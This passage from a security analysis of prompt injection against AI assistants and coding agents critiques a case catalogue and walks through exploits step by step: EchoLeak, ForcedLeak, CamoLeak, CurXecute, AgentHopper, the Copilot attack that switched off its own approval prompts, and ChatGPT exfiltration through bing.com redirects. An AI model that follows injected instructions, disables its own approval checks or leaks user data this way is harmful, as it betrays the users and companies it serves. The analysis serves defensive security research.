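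Web pages accounted for four of 12 cases in 2024 and two of 21 in the final period, or four of 21 if every named surface is counted. Their share fell because researchers had many more surfaces to try, not because web pages had become safer. Rehberger used web pages to compromise Devin in August 2025 and to compromise Claude Computer Use again that December.

The disappearance of direct prompts probably also reflects what the compilers found interesting. All four cases date from 2024, but people kept typing hostile prompts into chatbots in 2025. By then, the compilers may have thought a new attack by a user on his own chatbot was less worth including than one in which a stranger used a document to steal company data.

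Single months can distort the picture too. Eight of the 21 cases in the final period are dated August 2025, and four of those are Rehberger's. He was publishing a report a day that month under the heading "The Month of AI Bugs", as *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes. By 15 August his reports had covered ten products or product families, including Cursor, Claude Code and Google Jules. The cluster reflects one person's publishing schedule, and there is no reason to think the products became weaker that summer.

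The dates are approximate. Brodt and colleagues date ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce Agentforce, to July 2025, but their bibliography dates the blog post about it to September. They date one of the Devin attacks to August but its source to April. These differences don't change the three period totals, but they make a month-by-month chart unreliable.

### A selection of prominent cases

Brodt and colleagues call their cases "prominent" in the abstract and "popular" in their list of contributions. They give no search terms or criteria for including a case. They wanted to argue that prompt injection has developed into a form of malware with several stages, and for that they needed good examples more than a complete list. Ben Nassi, one of the co-authors, also co-wrote three of the 36 studies.

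Several omissions are easy to find:

- On 12 January 2026, Willison (2026) reported the Superhuman attack, in which one untrusted email led the assistant to send the contents of dozens of others to an attacker's Google Form.
- In 2025 he had reported an attack by PromptArmor on Antigravity, Google's coding environment, through a poisoned integration guide on the web.
- Chang and colleagues describe a GitHub issue that got an agent to copy information from private repositories into a public one.
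- Brodt and colleagues themselves cite HiddenLayer's September 2024 work on Gemini for Workspace, as an example of hiding instructions in document text of nearly the same colour as the background, but they leave it out of the table.
- They do the same with an August 2025 post by the security company Trail of Bits on attacking production AI systems through image scaling.

Adding these five would give web pages, repositories, email, documents and images one more case each. This would barely change the top of the ranking, but it would change the chronology, because the table's first case with a document as its only surface dates from January 2026, sixteen months after HiddenLayer's work. A surface's first appearance in the table is therefore a poor guide to when it first became exploitable. Neither column of the count includes a calendar-based attack on Gemini by the company Miggo, described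 by Last Week in AI, because its date is uncertain.

The table also mixes laboratory studies with exploits against products in use. Each takes up one row, so a demonstration on a test system counts as much as an attack that moved real money. Companies had deployed Slack AI, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Notion AI, but Prompt Infection concerns multi-agent systems in general, and another study lists its target only as a "GenAI-powered app". ArtPrompt tested whether models would produce harmful text, with no third-party victim or private data involved. The first entry, the 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues, appears under "Bing Chat, plugins", although most of its striking results came from mock applications. In the Freysa case, someone talked an AI agent into handing over $47,000 in cryptocurrency.

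Some of the paper's totals are inconsistent. Brodt and colleagues divide an attack into seven possible stages, from initial access through steps such as persistence (surviving into later sessions) and lateral movement (spreading to other systems) to the final harmful action. The abstract gives the number of attacks with four or more stages as at least 21, and the introduction gives it as at least fifteen. Their table of stages by period gives 22 (thirteen attacks with four stages and nine with five), as does a row-by-row count. The introduction's figure may come from the final period alone, which had fifteen. The text also gives both five and six as the number of 2024 attacks with persistence, and the rows show five. These discrepancies don't change the count of surfaces, but the paper's statistics are worth recounting from the rows before using them.

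Other samples give very different proportions. For *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) searched Google Scholar for "prompt injection attacks" and "LLM agent attacks". They excluded papers on jailbreaking and general agent safety, ended the search on 20 October 2025 and kept 37 attack papers. They classify 17 as direct and 20 as indirect, so direct attacks make up 46% of their sample, compared with 11% of the 36 cases. Academic researchers often test a bare model by typing into it, while people who publish exploits against products look for ways an attacker could harm the products' users. Wang and colleagues had a clearer search rule, but their sample is no more representative of real attacks.

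Chang and colleagues picked six public cases to illustrate as many different properties of attacks as possible, and they say the cases are not a comprehensive survey. In four of the six, the instructions arrived in a file: a spreadsheet, a PDF, a Word-style document and a skill file. By the strictest count, this was true of only two of the 36 in the larger set. Both sets were chosen by hand, so neither is reliable evidence of what share of prompt injections come through files.

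### What the count establishes about reachability

The 36 cases support the claim that text an attacker controls can reach a model through any of twelve kinds of surface and change what the model does. Each kind has at least one such case. The target was a named product or model for eleven of them, and agents using the Model Context Protocol in general for the other, the tool server. One sound demonstration is enough to show that a surface is reachable, so the biased selection of cases does little to weaken the claim, even for calendars, which have one case compared with eight for web pages.

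Vendors have since fixed some of the flaws. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes an attack that worked because Notion saved the assistant's edits to a document before the user approved them. By 8 January 2026, Notion had confirmed that a fix was in production.

A product may be vulnerable through a surface even if the table lists no such case. Both Claude Computer Use cases in the table began with web pages, but Chang and colleagues describe another in which the instructions were in a PDF that the user had asked Claude to follow. Claude rejected a plainly destructive command but carried out an encoded version. The table lists Microsoft 365 Copilot only under email, but in another of their examples, an apparently ordinary document about Albert Einstein got Copilot to ask whether its summary had been helpful. When the user answered, Copilot stored a malicious instruction in its memory. Researchers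 usually stop looking for entry points once they have a working attack to publish, so one case per product tends to understate the number of entry points.

Web pages account for 22% of the 36 cases, but this share does not measure how likely an attack is to come through a web page, or how likely a web page is to contain one. Nobody has recorded the totals needed to calculate either probability. Suppose the eight web page cases came from tests of 80 products that read web pages, and the one calendar case came from tests of five products that read calendars (the 80 and the five are invented). Web pages would have eight times as many cases, but the success rate would be 10% for web pages and 20% for calendars. Even these rates would describe only what researchers achieved. Criminals might ignore calendars altogether because email is cheaper to send in bulk.

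Some attacks are also unlikely to appear in such a table. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) lists selection bias among its limitations because sophisticated attackers may never disclose their successes. Common but trivial attempts are likely to be missing too. Khodayari and colleagues collected thousands of injected strings from live websites, but none of these would appear in a list of prominent exploits unless someone wrote it up.

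Expert rankings do not supply the missing frequencies. In August 2026, OWASP published the third version of its top ten risks for applications built on language models. Practitioners again ranked prompt injection first, although few incidents had been recorded, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The ranking reflects what practitioners fear an attacker could do, and the 36 cases give them good reason for that fear.

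## Repository content and coding agents

A coding agent is a program in which a language model edits files, runs commands and calls outside tools for a developer. It reads source code, bug reports and proposed changes, much of which strangers may have written, and it usually works with the developer's permissions. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025) points out that developers' laptops hold cloud keys, access tokens and logged-in sessions, so an attacker who takes over one machine may be able to move on to a company's servers.

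### Who can write to what

Repository content can affect an agent in three ways, and different people control each of them.

- **Text the model reads as data.** This includes code, comments, documentation, issues and pull requests (proposed changes). On most public projects, anyone with an account can open an issue or a pull request. In CamoLeak, for example, hidden text in a pull request led GitHub's Copilot Chat to leak private code.
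- **Files the software loads as settings.** A project can include files that determine which commands run at start-up and which tools the agent connects to. Anyone with commit access can change them, as Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, point out. An outsider can include such a file in a pull request, or publish a useful-looking project and wait for developers to download it.
- **Comments that trigger an agent in an automated build.** Some projects run agents on a server to review each pull request or sort each new issue. Anyone allowed to post there may be able to start the agent, with nobody watching.

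A model that never followed injected text would be safe from hostile comments in source code. That resistance would not help if the program around the model ran a command from a settings file before the model received any text.

### Injected text that removes the approval step

GitHub Copilot normally asks the developer before it runs a command. In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, Rehberger reports that Copilot's agent mode could write project files without asking, and that the changes took effect immediately. One of those files held the project's settings, including an experimental option to approve every action automatically.

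In the attack recorded as CVE-2025-53773, injected text told the model to turn on automatic approval, and Copilot stopped asking for confirmation. The same text then had Copilot run a command, which opened the calculator in the demonstration. The attack worked on Windows, macOS and Linux. A version with invisible instructions succeeded several times but was less reliable, and models often refused to follow them.

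Rehberger put the text in a source file because that was easiest to test, and noted that a web page, an issue or a tool's response could also deliver it. This appears to be the Copilot case that Brodt and colleagues list under code, issues and web pages. If so, counting every surface they list for this case would include issues and web pages, which his write-up does not demonstrate.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft later told him it was already tracking the problem, and it released a fix in August. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) includes a CISA assessment, dated 13 August, that lists no exploitation. The fix may have been incomplete. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* reproduces a November post by another researcher, Ari Marzouk, who claimed to have bypassed it and said Microsoft had released a further fix under CVE-2025-64660.

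CurXecute was a similar attack on Anysphere's Cursor. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes a developer who has connected Cursor to Slack through an MCP server. An attacker posts a message in a public channel, and Cursor fetches it when the developer asks about the channel. The message causes the model to add an entry to the file that lists Cursor's tools. Cursor immediately starts any new tool in that list, so the command in the entry runs on the developer's machine. In the demonstration, the command only created an empty file.

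Abu and Anysphere disagree about which check was missing. According to Abu, a suggested edit to the tool list reached the disk and ran even if the user rejected it. According to Anysphere's description in GCVE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025), editing an existing file of this kind required approval, but creating a new one did not. On that account, a developer whose project already had a tool list would have been asked to approve the change. Abu and Anysphere also give different version numbers for the fix, 1.3 and 1.3.9.

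Anysphere wrote in its advisory, quoted by SecurityWeek, that an attacker would have to chain the flaw with "a separate prompt injection vulnerability". The company therefore fixed the step that let a changed file run a command, but a Slack message could still steer the model. The Stack reported that GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin, in tests of Copilot Chat, could reliably trick even the most resistant model, Claude Sonnet 4.

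### AgentHopper

Rehberger also tested whether such an attack could spread. Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper* describes a self-copying program that used flaws in four agents: GitHub Copilot, Amp Code, Amazon Q Developer and AWS Kiro. One injected prompt contained separate instructions for each agent, so the attacker did not need to know which one a developer used.

The infected agent downloads AgentHopper and runs it. The program looks for other repositories on the machine, inserts the prompt into their files and pushes the changes to GitHub. When a second developer downloads one of those repositories and has an agent work on the infected file, the process repeats on that developer's machine.

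Rehberger ran this in his own environment, with a safety switch that asked for his approval before infecting each repository. Vendors had patched all four flaws by the time he published. The experiment showed that one prompt could work across several products, but Rehberger did not estimate how fast such a program would spread among real developers. He recommends protecting signing keys with a passphrase and blocking direct changes to a project's main branch, either of which would stop the program.

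### Model, software or both

The Copilot and Cursor attacks would fail if the model ignored everything the attacker wrote, although each also needed a missing check in the software. Attacks using two flaws in Claude Code would work even if the model ignored that text.

Claude Code reads a settings file stored with the project so that everyone on a team gets the same configuration. Donenfeld and Vanunu of Check Point first looked at hooks, commands that the tool runs automatically at set moments. When they opened a project with a hostile hook and accepted the general request to trust its files, the command ran without asking for further confirmation. Anthropic responded with a clearer warning.

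Donenfeld and Vanunu then found a way to avoid the warning. A project could define its own MCP servers and approve them on the user's behalf in the settings file. Claude Code started those servers before the user had answered the trust dialog, and the calculator opened on top of it. This consent bypass is CVE-2025-59536. For the separate hooks flaw, they list a GitHub advisory but no CVE number.

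CVE-2026-21852 let a project's settings redirect Claude Code's requests from Anthropic's web address to an attacker's. The tool sent several requests before the user had answered the trust dialog, and each contained the user's API key, the secret that identifies a paying account. Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that a stolen key could also expose files that colleagues had uploaded to a shared workspace. Anthropic blocked downloads of uploaded files, but the researchers had Claude make a copy, which they could download.

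Neither flaw required misleading the model. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) classes the consent bypass as code injection. The Spanish national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE) entry *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) classes the key leak as insufficiently protected credentials. Brodt and colleagues' definition of promptware excludes attacks that do not start with a prompt, so by that definition neither flaw should be counted as a prompt injection.

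Eclipse Theia falls in between. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-46580* (2026), versions before 1.71.0 automatically loaded prompt templates from the project, and these could replace the agent's system prompt. An attacker could combine this with other features to leak data or run commands. The attack works through the model, but even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would have followed the attacker's text, because Theia presented it as the operator's instructions. The Eclipse Foundation filed the flaw under both CWE-1427 and a class for including functionality from an untrusted source.

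| Flaw | Attacker's input | Must the model follow it? | Defect in the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53773 (Copilot) | Text in a source file | Yes | The agent could switch off its own approval prompts |
| CurXecute (Cursor) | Slack message | Yes | A new tool entry ran without approval |
| CVE-2025-59536 (Claude Code) | Settings and tool files | No | Commands ran before the user answered the trust dialog |
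| CVE-2026-21852 (Claude Code) | Settings file | No | Requests carried the API key to the attacker's address before the user answered |
| CVE-2026-46580 (Theia) | Prompt template | Yes | The editor loaded the template as the system prompt |

### Whether opening a repository implies trust

Vendors reject some reports on the grounds that a developer who opens a project has chosen to trust it. Microsoft's editor VS Code has a Workspace Trust feature, which blocks automatic tasks until the user confirms a folder is safe. Cursor has the same feature, but it is turned off by default, as Oasis Security reported in September 2025. A project could therefore run a command as soon as someone opened its folder, without involving a model.

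Imperva's *Cursor's Magic Comes with a Catch* reports that someone had already raised this complaint on GitHub in November 2023, and that the maintainer replied that users could turn Workspace Trust on. Anysphere gave Oasis much the same answer two years later and promised better guidance. Help Net Security's *Default Cursor setting can be exploited to run malicious code* (2025) notes that the company did not mention changing the default. According to SOCRadar, Anysphere advised users to enable Workspace Trust or use a basic text editor for suspicious repositories.

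Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published in May 2026, showed that Claude Code starts a project's MCP servers with all the user's privileges once the user accepts the trust dialog. Adversa says Anthropic declined the report because, in Anthropic's view, accepting the dialog means consenting to the project's whole configuration. By that reasoning, CVE-2025-59536 was a vulnerability because the code ran before the user had answered the dialog.

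Adversa accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but argues that users do not know what they are agreeing to. Before version 2.1, the dialog warned that the project's tool file could execute code, and offered to continue with those tools disabled. The newer dialog asks whether the user created or trusts the project, and does not mention tools. The earlier warning appears to be the one Anthropic introduced after the report about hooks. If so, version 2.1 partly undid that fix.

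Adversa also objects that a setting that lets Claude's built-in tools act without approval triggers a red warning that defaults to refusal, while settings that start a stranger's programs trigger no such warning. Anthropic replied that the settings operate on different surfaces and that the extra warning adds a layer of protection to one of them. A more informative dialog is feasible, since Google's Gemini CLI lists the servers by name. Cursor's command-line tool gives a warning without a list, and GitHub's Copilot CLI asks only a general question. In all four tools, the default answer is yes.

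Anthropic's position is reasonable for a developer who was going to run the project's code anyway, but weaker for someone who opens an unfamiliar project to decide whether to trust it. It also offers no protection against injected text, because a stranger can post an issue containing hostile instructions even in a project whose maintainers the developer has good reason to trust.

The dispute also affects the public record. A flaw that lets a project start its own tools just before the user presses Enter at the trust dialog gets a CVE number, but it may not get one if the tools start just afterwards. More CVEs have since been issued for Claude Code because project content took effect before the user accepted the dialog. *The Repo Shouldn't Get to Vote on Its Own Trust* (Crosley, 2026) describes two bypasses that Anthropic published within six weeks in March and April 2026. In the March case,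 Claude Code read a permissive setting from the project before checking whether the user trusted the project.

### Agents in build pipelines

A build server has nobody to answer a trust dialog. Many projects use GitHub Actions, a service that runs a prepared workflow when someone opens an issue or proposes a change. If the workflow passes that person's text to an agent, a stranger can give the agent instructions directly, on a server that may hold keys for publishing software.

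Daelman's *PromptPwnd* reported in December 2025 that this arrangement had exposed at least five Fortune 500 companies. Their workflows were vulnerable, but that does not mean anyone had attacked them. Google's repository for Gemini CLI was also vulnerable, and the company patched it within four days. According to CyberScoop, Daelman claimed that the findings were the first evidence of prompt injection affecting real software projects on platforms like GitHub.

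In April 2026, Aonan Guan and two colleagues from Johns Hopkins University published "Comment and Control", a set of attacks on Claude Code Security Review, Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent, all of which run in GitHub Actions. According to SecurityWeek, a crafted pull request title made Claude Code Security Review run commands, extract credentials and reveal them in its security findings or the build log. With Gemini CLI Action, comments on an issue were enough to obtain a full API key.

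Claw Times, a minor news site that cites The Register, says all three vendors paid bounties but none issued a CVE number or a public advisory. If that is right, every count based on CVE records omits a serious group of attacks on coding agents.

Adversa found a variant that works without misleading the model. Anthropic's official GitHub action for Claude Code skips the trust dialog and enables the project's MCP servers automatically. A pull request that adds one tool file can therefore run a program on the build server. In a test on Adversa's own repository, the program sent out all the server's environment variables, including a secret the researchers had planted. The risk from outsiders depends on whether the workflow runs on unreviewed changes and which secrets the server holds, so Adversa recommends running the agent only on reviewed code.

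These were all demonstrations, unlike the confirmed attacks involving the coding tools Cline and Amazon Q.

### Greater danger or easier discovery

Coding agents may appear so often in the public record because they are more dangerous than other assistants, or because their flaws are easier to find and register. Good evidence supports both explanations.

A successful injection can do more damage through a coding agent than through an email assistant. An email assistant that follows hostile text can leak or send messages. The Copilot and Cursor attacks let the attacker run any command the developer could run, including commands that read the mail on the same machine. Failures are also widespread. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Marzouk found more than 30 flaws in AI code editors and extensions, including Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot and Cline, over six months in a project he called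 IDEsaster. It also reports that attack chains affected every editor he tested. This second finding is stronger evidence than the number of flaws, because a count alone would leave out any editors in which he found none.

But the same project shows how much one person can add to the record. Marzouk's flaws had received 24 CVE numbers by December 2025, nearly as many as the 29 records that CIRCL's list linked to CWE-1427 almost a year later. The Copilot flaw seems to have been easy to find. Rehberger says Markus Vervier of Persistent Security reported it too, and that Marzouk apparently discovered it in parallel.

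Because these tools are installed locally, researchers can read the settings files, repeat an attack as often as they like and put only their own machines at risk. Donenfeld and Vanunu found the API key leak by routing Claude Code's traffic through an interception tool on their own computer, just to see what the program sent. Some products, such as Theia, are open source, so anyone can read the code that loads a file. A hosted email assistant does much of the equivalent processing on the vendor's servers, where outsiders can't inspect it.

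Flaws in installed software also get CVE numbers more readily than flaws in hosted services. Anthropic published advisories for Claude Code even though its standard auto-update installed the fixes. The build-server attacks also targeted coding agents and exposed valuable credentials but reportedly produced no CVE numbers, so danger alone can't explain the difference.

Coding agents probably have so many records largely because their vulnerabilities are easy to find and register. The severity of those vulnerabilities comes from the agents' permissions. A company deciding which agent to restrict first has good reason to start with one that can run commands, but it can't conclude from the counts that its email assistant is safer from injection.

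## How stolen data leaves, compared with how the injection enters

Once an injection has run a command on a developer's laptop, the attacker may need nothing more. To read someone's email, however, an attacker also needs an exfiltration channel, because the assistant shows its answer to the victim, not the attacker. That channel usually depends on a different flaw from the one that let the injected text in, so an "email attack" on an assistant may rely on several flaws unrelated to email.

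### Five exits

The attacks published so far mostly use five exits:

- Automatic image loading: the victim's browser requests an image whose address contains the stolen data, as in the example of the purchasing manager.
- Clickable links: the address works the same way, but nothing leaves until the victim clicks.
- Allowed domains: many products give the browser a content security policy, which lists the domains it may load images from. The attacker looks for a listed domain that will forward his request, or one that he can buy.
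- Outgoing messages: the agent sends or posts the data somewhere the attacker can read it, or posts a link that leaks it through a chat app's preview.
- Tool calls: the agent uses one of its tools to pass on the data. In an attack that Willison covered in October 2025, injected text told a browser agent to read the title of the latest email in Gmail, then open a web address containing that title.

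The grid below sorts attacks by how the injection enters and how the stolen data leaves. Attacks that send data out through an allowed domain also use an image or a link, but the grid lists them only under the allowed domain. An empty cell means only that none of these attacks used that combination.

| Injection surface | Automatic image | Allowed domain | Clickable link | Outgoing message | Tool call |
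|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Bing Chat (2023) | ChatGPT (2025) | Bing Chat (2023) | | Devin (2025) |
| Email | | EchoLeak (2025) | EchoLeak, one-click version | | |
| Workplace chat | | | Slack AI (2024) | | |
| Web form | | ForcedLeak (2025) | | | |
| Repository | | CamoLeak (2025) | | Comment and Control (2026) | |
| Not specified | | | | Link previews (2026) | Browser agent (2025) |

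Four of the five named surfaces appear in the allowed-domain column, all with attacks from 2025. Microsoft restricted Bing Chat's images to trusted domains in 2023. As other vendors adopted similar rules, researchers probably turned to the domains those rules allowed.

Exits can also stay in use for years. PromptArmor exploited link previews in 2026, but *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) had described the same leak in Slack and Discord in August 2024. Willison also passed on Rehberger's advice that apps posting to Slack can turn the previews off.

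### EchoLeak step by step

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and Teams chats. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research group of the company Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal this material by sending one email. Its head, Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains the chain:

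1. The attacker emails an employee. Microsoft screened such text with a classifier meant to catch injections, but this email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so it got through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email as relevant. To make this more likely, Aim wrote one long email with sections on many ordinary office topics, such as staff leave, and repeated the instructions in each.
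3. Copilot now has the attacker's text and the company's internal material in the same context. The text tells it to pick the most sensitive item and add it to a web address.
4. Copilot writes its answer. It normally removed links to outside sites, but its filter missed a format in which the address is separate from the link text. If the employee clicked the link, the data left.
5. To avoid needing the click, Aim had Copilot write the address as an image. The content security policy blocked the attacker's domain, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it. The browser sent the request to Teams, and Teams forwarded it to the attacker's server.

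The email also told its reader not to refer to it "for compliance reasons", which kept it out of the sources Copilot cited.

Steps 4 and 5 depended on a gap in a link filter and a forwarding service on an allowed domain. Both are ordinary web security problems, and fixing them would have blocked this route but would not have made Copilot ignore the email. Aim had first found a forwarding service in SharePoint, which worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. It kept looking and found the Teams service, which required no such step. The email played the same part in both versions of the attack.

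*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May and that the advisory for CVE-2025-32711 came out on 11 June, together with Aim's findings. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that users did not need to act.

It is less clear which steps Microsoft fixed. Ravia does not list the repairs, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* has a dash in place of the affected version. Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot now strips embedded images and links in the missed format from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications in some contexts. They worked only from public information and did not reproduce the attack. If they are right, the first change removes the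 attacker's prepared address and the second keeps some outside email away from the model. Neither would stop Copilot from following instructions in an email it does read. These accounts also don't establish whether Microsoft closed the forwarding service in Teams.

Microsoft gave the whole chain one CVE number, although a link filter and a forwarding service can be fixed separately. It has since published CVE-2026-42824 for another information leak in the same product, noting that it had "fully mitigated" the flaw and was issuing the number for transparency. An administrator can't tell from that wording whether Microsoft blocked the path the injection used to enter, the path the data used to leave, or both.

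### Slack AI, ForcedLeak and CamoLeak

Three other attacks entered through different surfaces, and each needed its own way out.

| | Reported to vendor | Fixed | Published | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | 14 August 2024 | A day after publication | August 2024 | Unclear |
| ForcedLeak | 28 July 2025 | 8 September 2025 | 25 September 2025 | Recovered the expired domain and restricted outgoing addresses |
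| CamoLeak | June 2025 | 14 August 2025 | 8 October 2025 | Turned off images in Copilot Chat |

Slack AI answers questions from a company's Slack messages, including messages in public channels the user has never joined. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attacker with a workspace account who creates a public channel, stays its only member and posts instructions there. A developer has saved an API key in a private channel and later asks Slack AI for it. Slack AI retrieves both messages and replies with a false error message and a link to log in again. The link contains the key, so clicking it sends the key to the attacker. In PromptArmor's test, the answer cited only the developer's private channel.

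Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient and that all members could search public channels by design. The reply addressed how the attacker's message reached the model, but not the link that took the key out. PromptArmor then published its findings, and Slack announced a patch the next day, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*. That headline focused on phishing, while Dark Reading's *Slack Patches AI Bug That Let Attackers Steal Data From Private Channels* focused on the stolen data. PromptArmor had shown both, so a catalog built from headlines could list one flaw under two kinds of harm.

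Noma Security found the ForcedLeak flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. The injection entered through Salesforce's Web-to-Lead form, which companies use to collect enquiries from their websites. Noma put its instructions in the form's description field, which accepted 42,000 characters, while the name and email fields accepted 80 at most (Noma's report, reposted as *ForcedLeak* by Nytro, 2025). When an employee asked Agentforce to deal with the enquiry, the agent looked up other customers' email addresses and put them in an image address.

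Salesforce's content security policy would have blocked an unknown domain, but one domain on its list of allowed domains had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. Noma claims that exfiltration would have been impossible without buying the domain. That may be too strong, because in Noma's test the employee also asked Agentforce to draft an email to the enquirer with its answers. An employee who sent such a draft without reading it closely might have emailed the attacker the same data.

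Salesforce's main fix for ForcedLeak was to begin enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for its agents on 8 September, according to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. In a statement quoted in The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025), Salesforce described this as a control on data leaving "after a successful prompt injection", so the company was planning for some injections to succeed.

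CamoLeak affected Copilot Chat, the assistant built into GitHub. Omer Mayraz of Legit Security hid instructions in comments that the website did not display. According to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories*, he extracted Amazon cloud keys and descriptions of unpatched flaws from private repositories. The data left through Camo, GitHub's image proxy, which the content security policy allowed. Nudge Security advises companies to check Copilot's past answers for long sequences of images, which suggests the data left in small pieces.

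GitHub responded by disabling all images in Copilot Chat. Mayraz writes in Legit Security's *CamoLeak* that he could also control Copilot's answers and make it suggest malicious code or links. Disabling images blocked the route he had used to take data out, but would not by itself stop hidden text from making Copilot suggest malicious code.

### Tenable's three entrances to ChatGPT

The Slack, Salesforce and GitHub attacks each used one route to get the injection in and one route to get the data out. In November 2025, the security company Tenable published a set of ChatGPT flaws with three routes in that could be combined with the same route out. Its report, *HackedGPT*, lists seven vulnerabilities and techniques, most of which the researchers studied on GPT-4o.

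The injection entered ChatGPT in three ways. The first was a comment under a blog post that the user asked ChatGPT to summarise. The second was a website that ChatGPT found on its own while answering a question. Tenable set up such sites on obscure topics and served the injection only to OpenAI's browsing system. The third was a link to ChatGPT with a question in the web address. ChatGPT submitted the question automatically when the user opened the link.

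To guard against injections from web pages, OpenAI had a separate model, SearchGPT, read the pages without access to the user's memories or past conversation. Tenable bypassed this by making SearchGPT end its answer with new instructions, which ChatGPT read as part of the conversation and followed. A flaw in how the ChatGPT website displayed code blocks hid the instructions from the user.

To get stolen data out of ChatGPT, Tenable had to get past a check that OpenAI runs on most web addresses before showing them. The check always accepted bing.com, and Bing gives every site in its search results a bing.com address that redirects to it. These addresses can't be altered to hold stolen text, so Tenable had Bing index a separate page for each letter of the alphabet. ChatGPT could then spell out a secret by loading the matching images in order.

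In another demonstration, the injection stored an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to leak data with every answer. Closing the Bing route would stop those leaks, but the stored instruction would remain until someone deleted it. Tenable says it worked with OpenAI to fix some of the flaws, and that several demonstrations still succeeded on GPT-5.

Exploits against different companies' products repeatedly send data out in the same way. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, Willison (2025) called the exploit an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, where a model puts private data into the address of a link. He uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the underlying combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. Ravia likewise told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak. He sells defences against such attacks, but both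 exploits did send data out through an image request to an allowed domain. The injection entered through an email in EchoLeak and a web form in ForcedLeak.

### What a fixed CVE leaves open

Suppose an assistant reads three surfaces (email, shared documents and calendar entries) and can leak data through two exits (images and links). If an injection on any surface can use either exit, there are 3 × 2 = 6 routes. Blocking images removes three of them, while blocking calendar entries removes two. In general, with s surfaces and e exits, blocking one exit removes s routes and blocking one surface removes e.

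Suppose a researcher publishes only the attack in which the injection enters through email and the data leaves through images, and the vendor blocks images. The public record then contains one fixed email attack. Blocking images also closed two unpublished routes, from documents and from calendars, so the record understates what the fix achieved. But email is still not safe, because an attacker can send the data out through a link instead.

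Real products are less uniform than this. For example, SearchGPT had no access to the user's memories, so an injected web page needed an extra step that an injected email might not. An exit can also work for injections through surfaces that the vendor adds later. Slack AI began reading uploaded files on 14 August 2024, the day PromptArmor reported its flaw. PromptArmor expected that instructions hidden in a PDF could use the same link, but it had tested Slack AI before the change and did not try this.

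Attackers could still inject prompts through Salesforce's public forms after the company restricted the addresses its agents could contact. In April 2026, seven months after that restriction, OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) recorded new findings by Capsule Security that public forms again let attackers extract company data from Agentforce, and also from Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Salesforce and Microsoft both issued patches.

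Counting fixed CVEs by surface therefore means counting attack routes that someone published and a vendor blocked at some step.

### Attacks that need no exit

Counting the ways stolen data can leave seems more useful than counting the ways an injection can enter, because a vendor can list every domain from which its product may load an image but not every wording that might steer a model. The published fixes for Bing Chat, ForcedLeak and CamoLeak all targeted the way data left. One unsafe domain on the list can still let data out, as Microsoft and Salesforce both found, but the vendor can at least check the list.

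Reddy and Gujral compared eight defences against the steps of EchoLeak, and their table also supports defending the exits. They expect a strict content security policy to stop the automatic leak, but mark separating trusted from untrusted text as failing to stop it. This is weak evidence because the comparison is theoretical. One sentence refers to "our tests", but they state elsewhere that they ran no experiments. The rating for separation also conflicts with their argument that a hard separation could have blocked EchoLeak.

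The larger problem is that many attacks don't send data anywhere. The injection that turned off GitHub Copilot's approval prompts could run a command without leaking anything first. In the Freysa case, the attacker got money rather than data. PromptArmor's phishing version of the Slack attack used a link with no stolen data in it, so a filter that searches outgoing addresses for secrets would have found nothing. Even attacks that spy on people may not send the data out through a web address. Brodt and colleagues include unauthorised video streaming of users, which an image filter would not stop.

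Salesforce had to deal separately with attacks that don't send data to an outside address. According to its *Security Advisories*, on 14 August 2025 it made Agentforce ask a person for confirmation before updating customers' contact details. On 25 August it extended this to eight more actions, including cancelling an order and resetting a password. Salesforce described both changes as precautions against prompt injection and did not report an attack. The list of trusted addresses that it enforced in September could not stop an agent from cancelling an order, because the agent can do that without contacting any outside address.

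Counting exits therefore works reasonably well for data theft within one product, but it misses attacks that change something. A better measure for those attacks is the number of harmful actions an agent can take without confirmation. That number varies between customers of the same vendor. Salesforce, for example, changed its own standard actions but only recommended that companies require confirmation for the sensitive actions they had built themselves.

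## Zero-click claims and what the victim must do

Once Salesforce's agents required confirmation before cancelling an order, an attacker needed an employee's approval as well as a successful injection. Researchers usually describe the victim's part in an attack by counting clicks. In phone security, "zero-click" normally means a message can take over a phone on arrival, even if the owner never opens it. Most AI attacks called zero-click work only after the victim asks the assistant for something.

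### A scale of involvement

Five levels describe the victim's part more precisely than a number of clicks:

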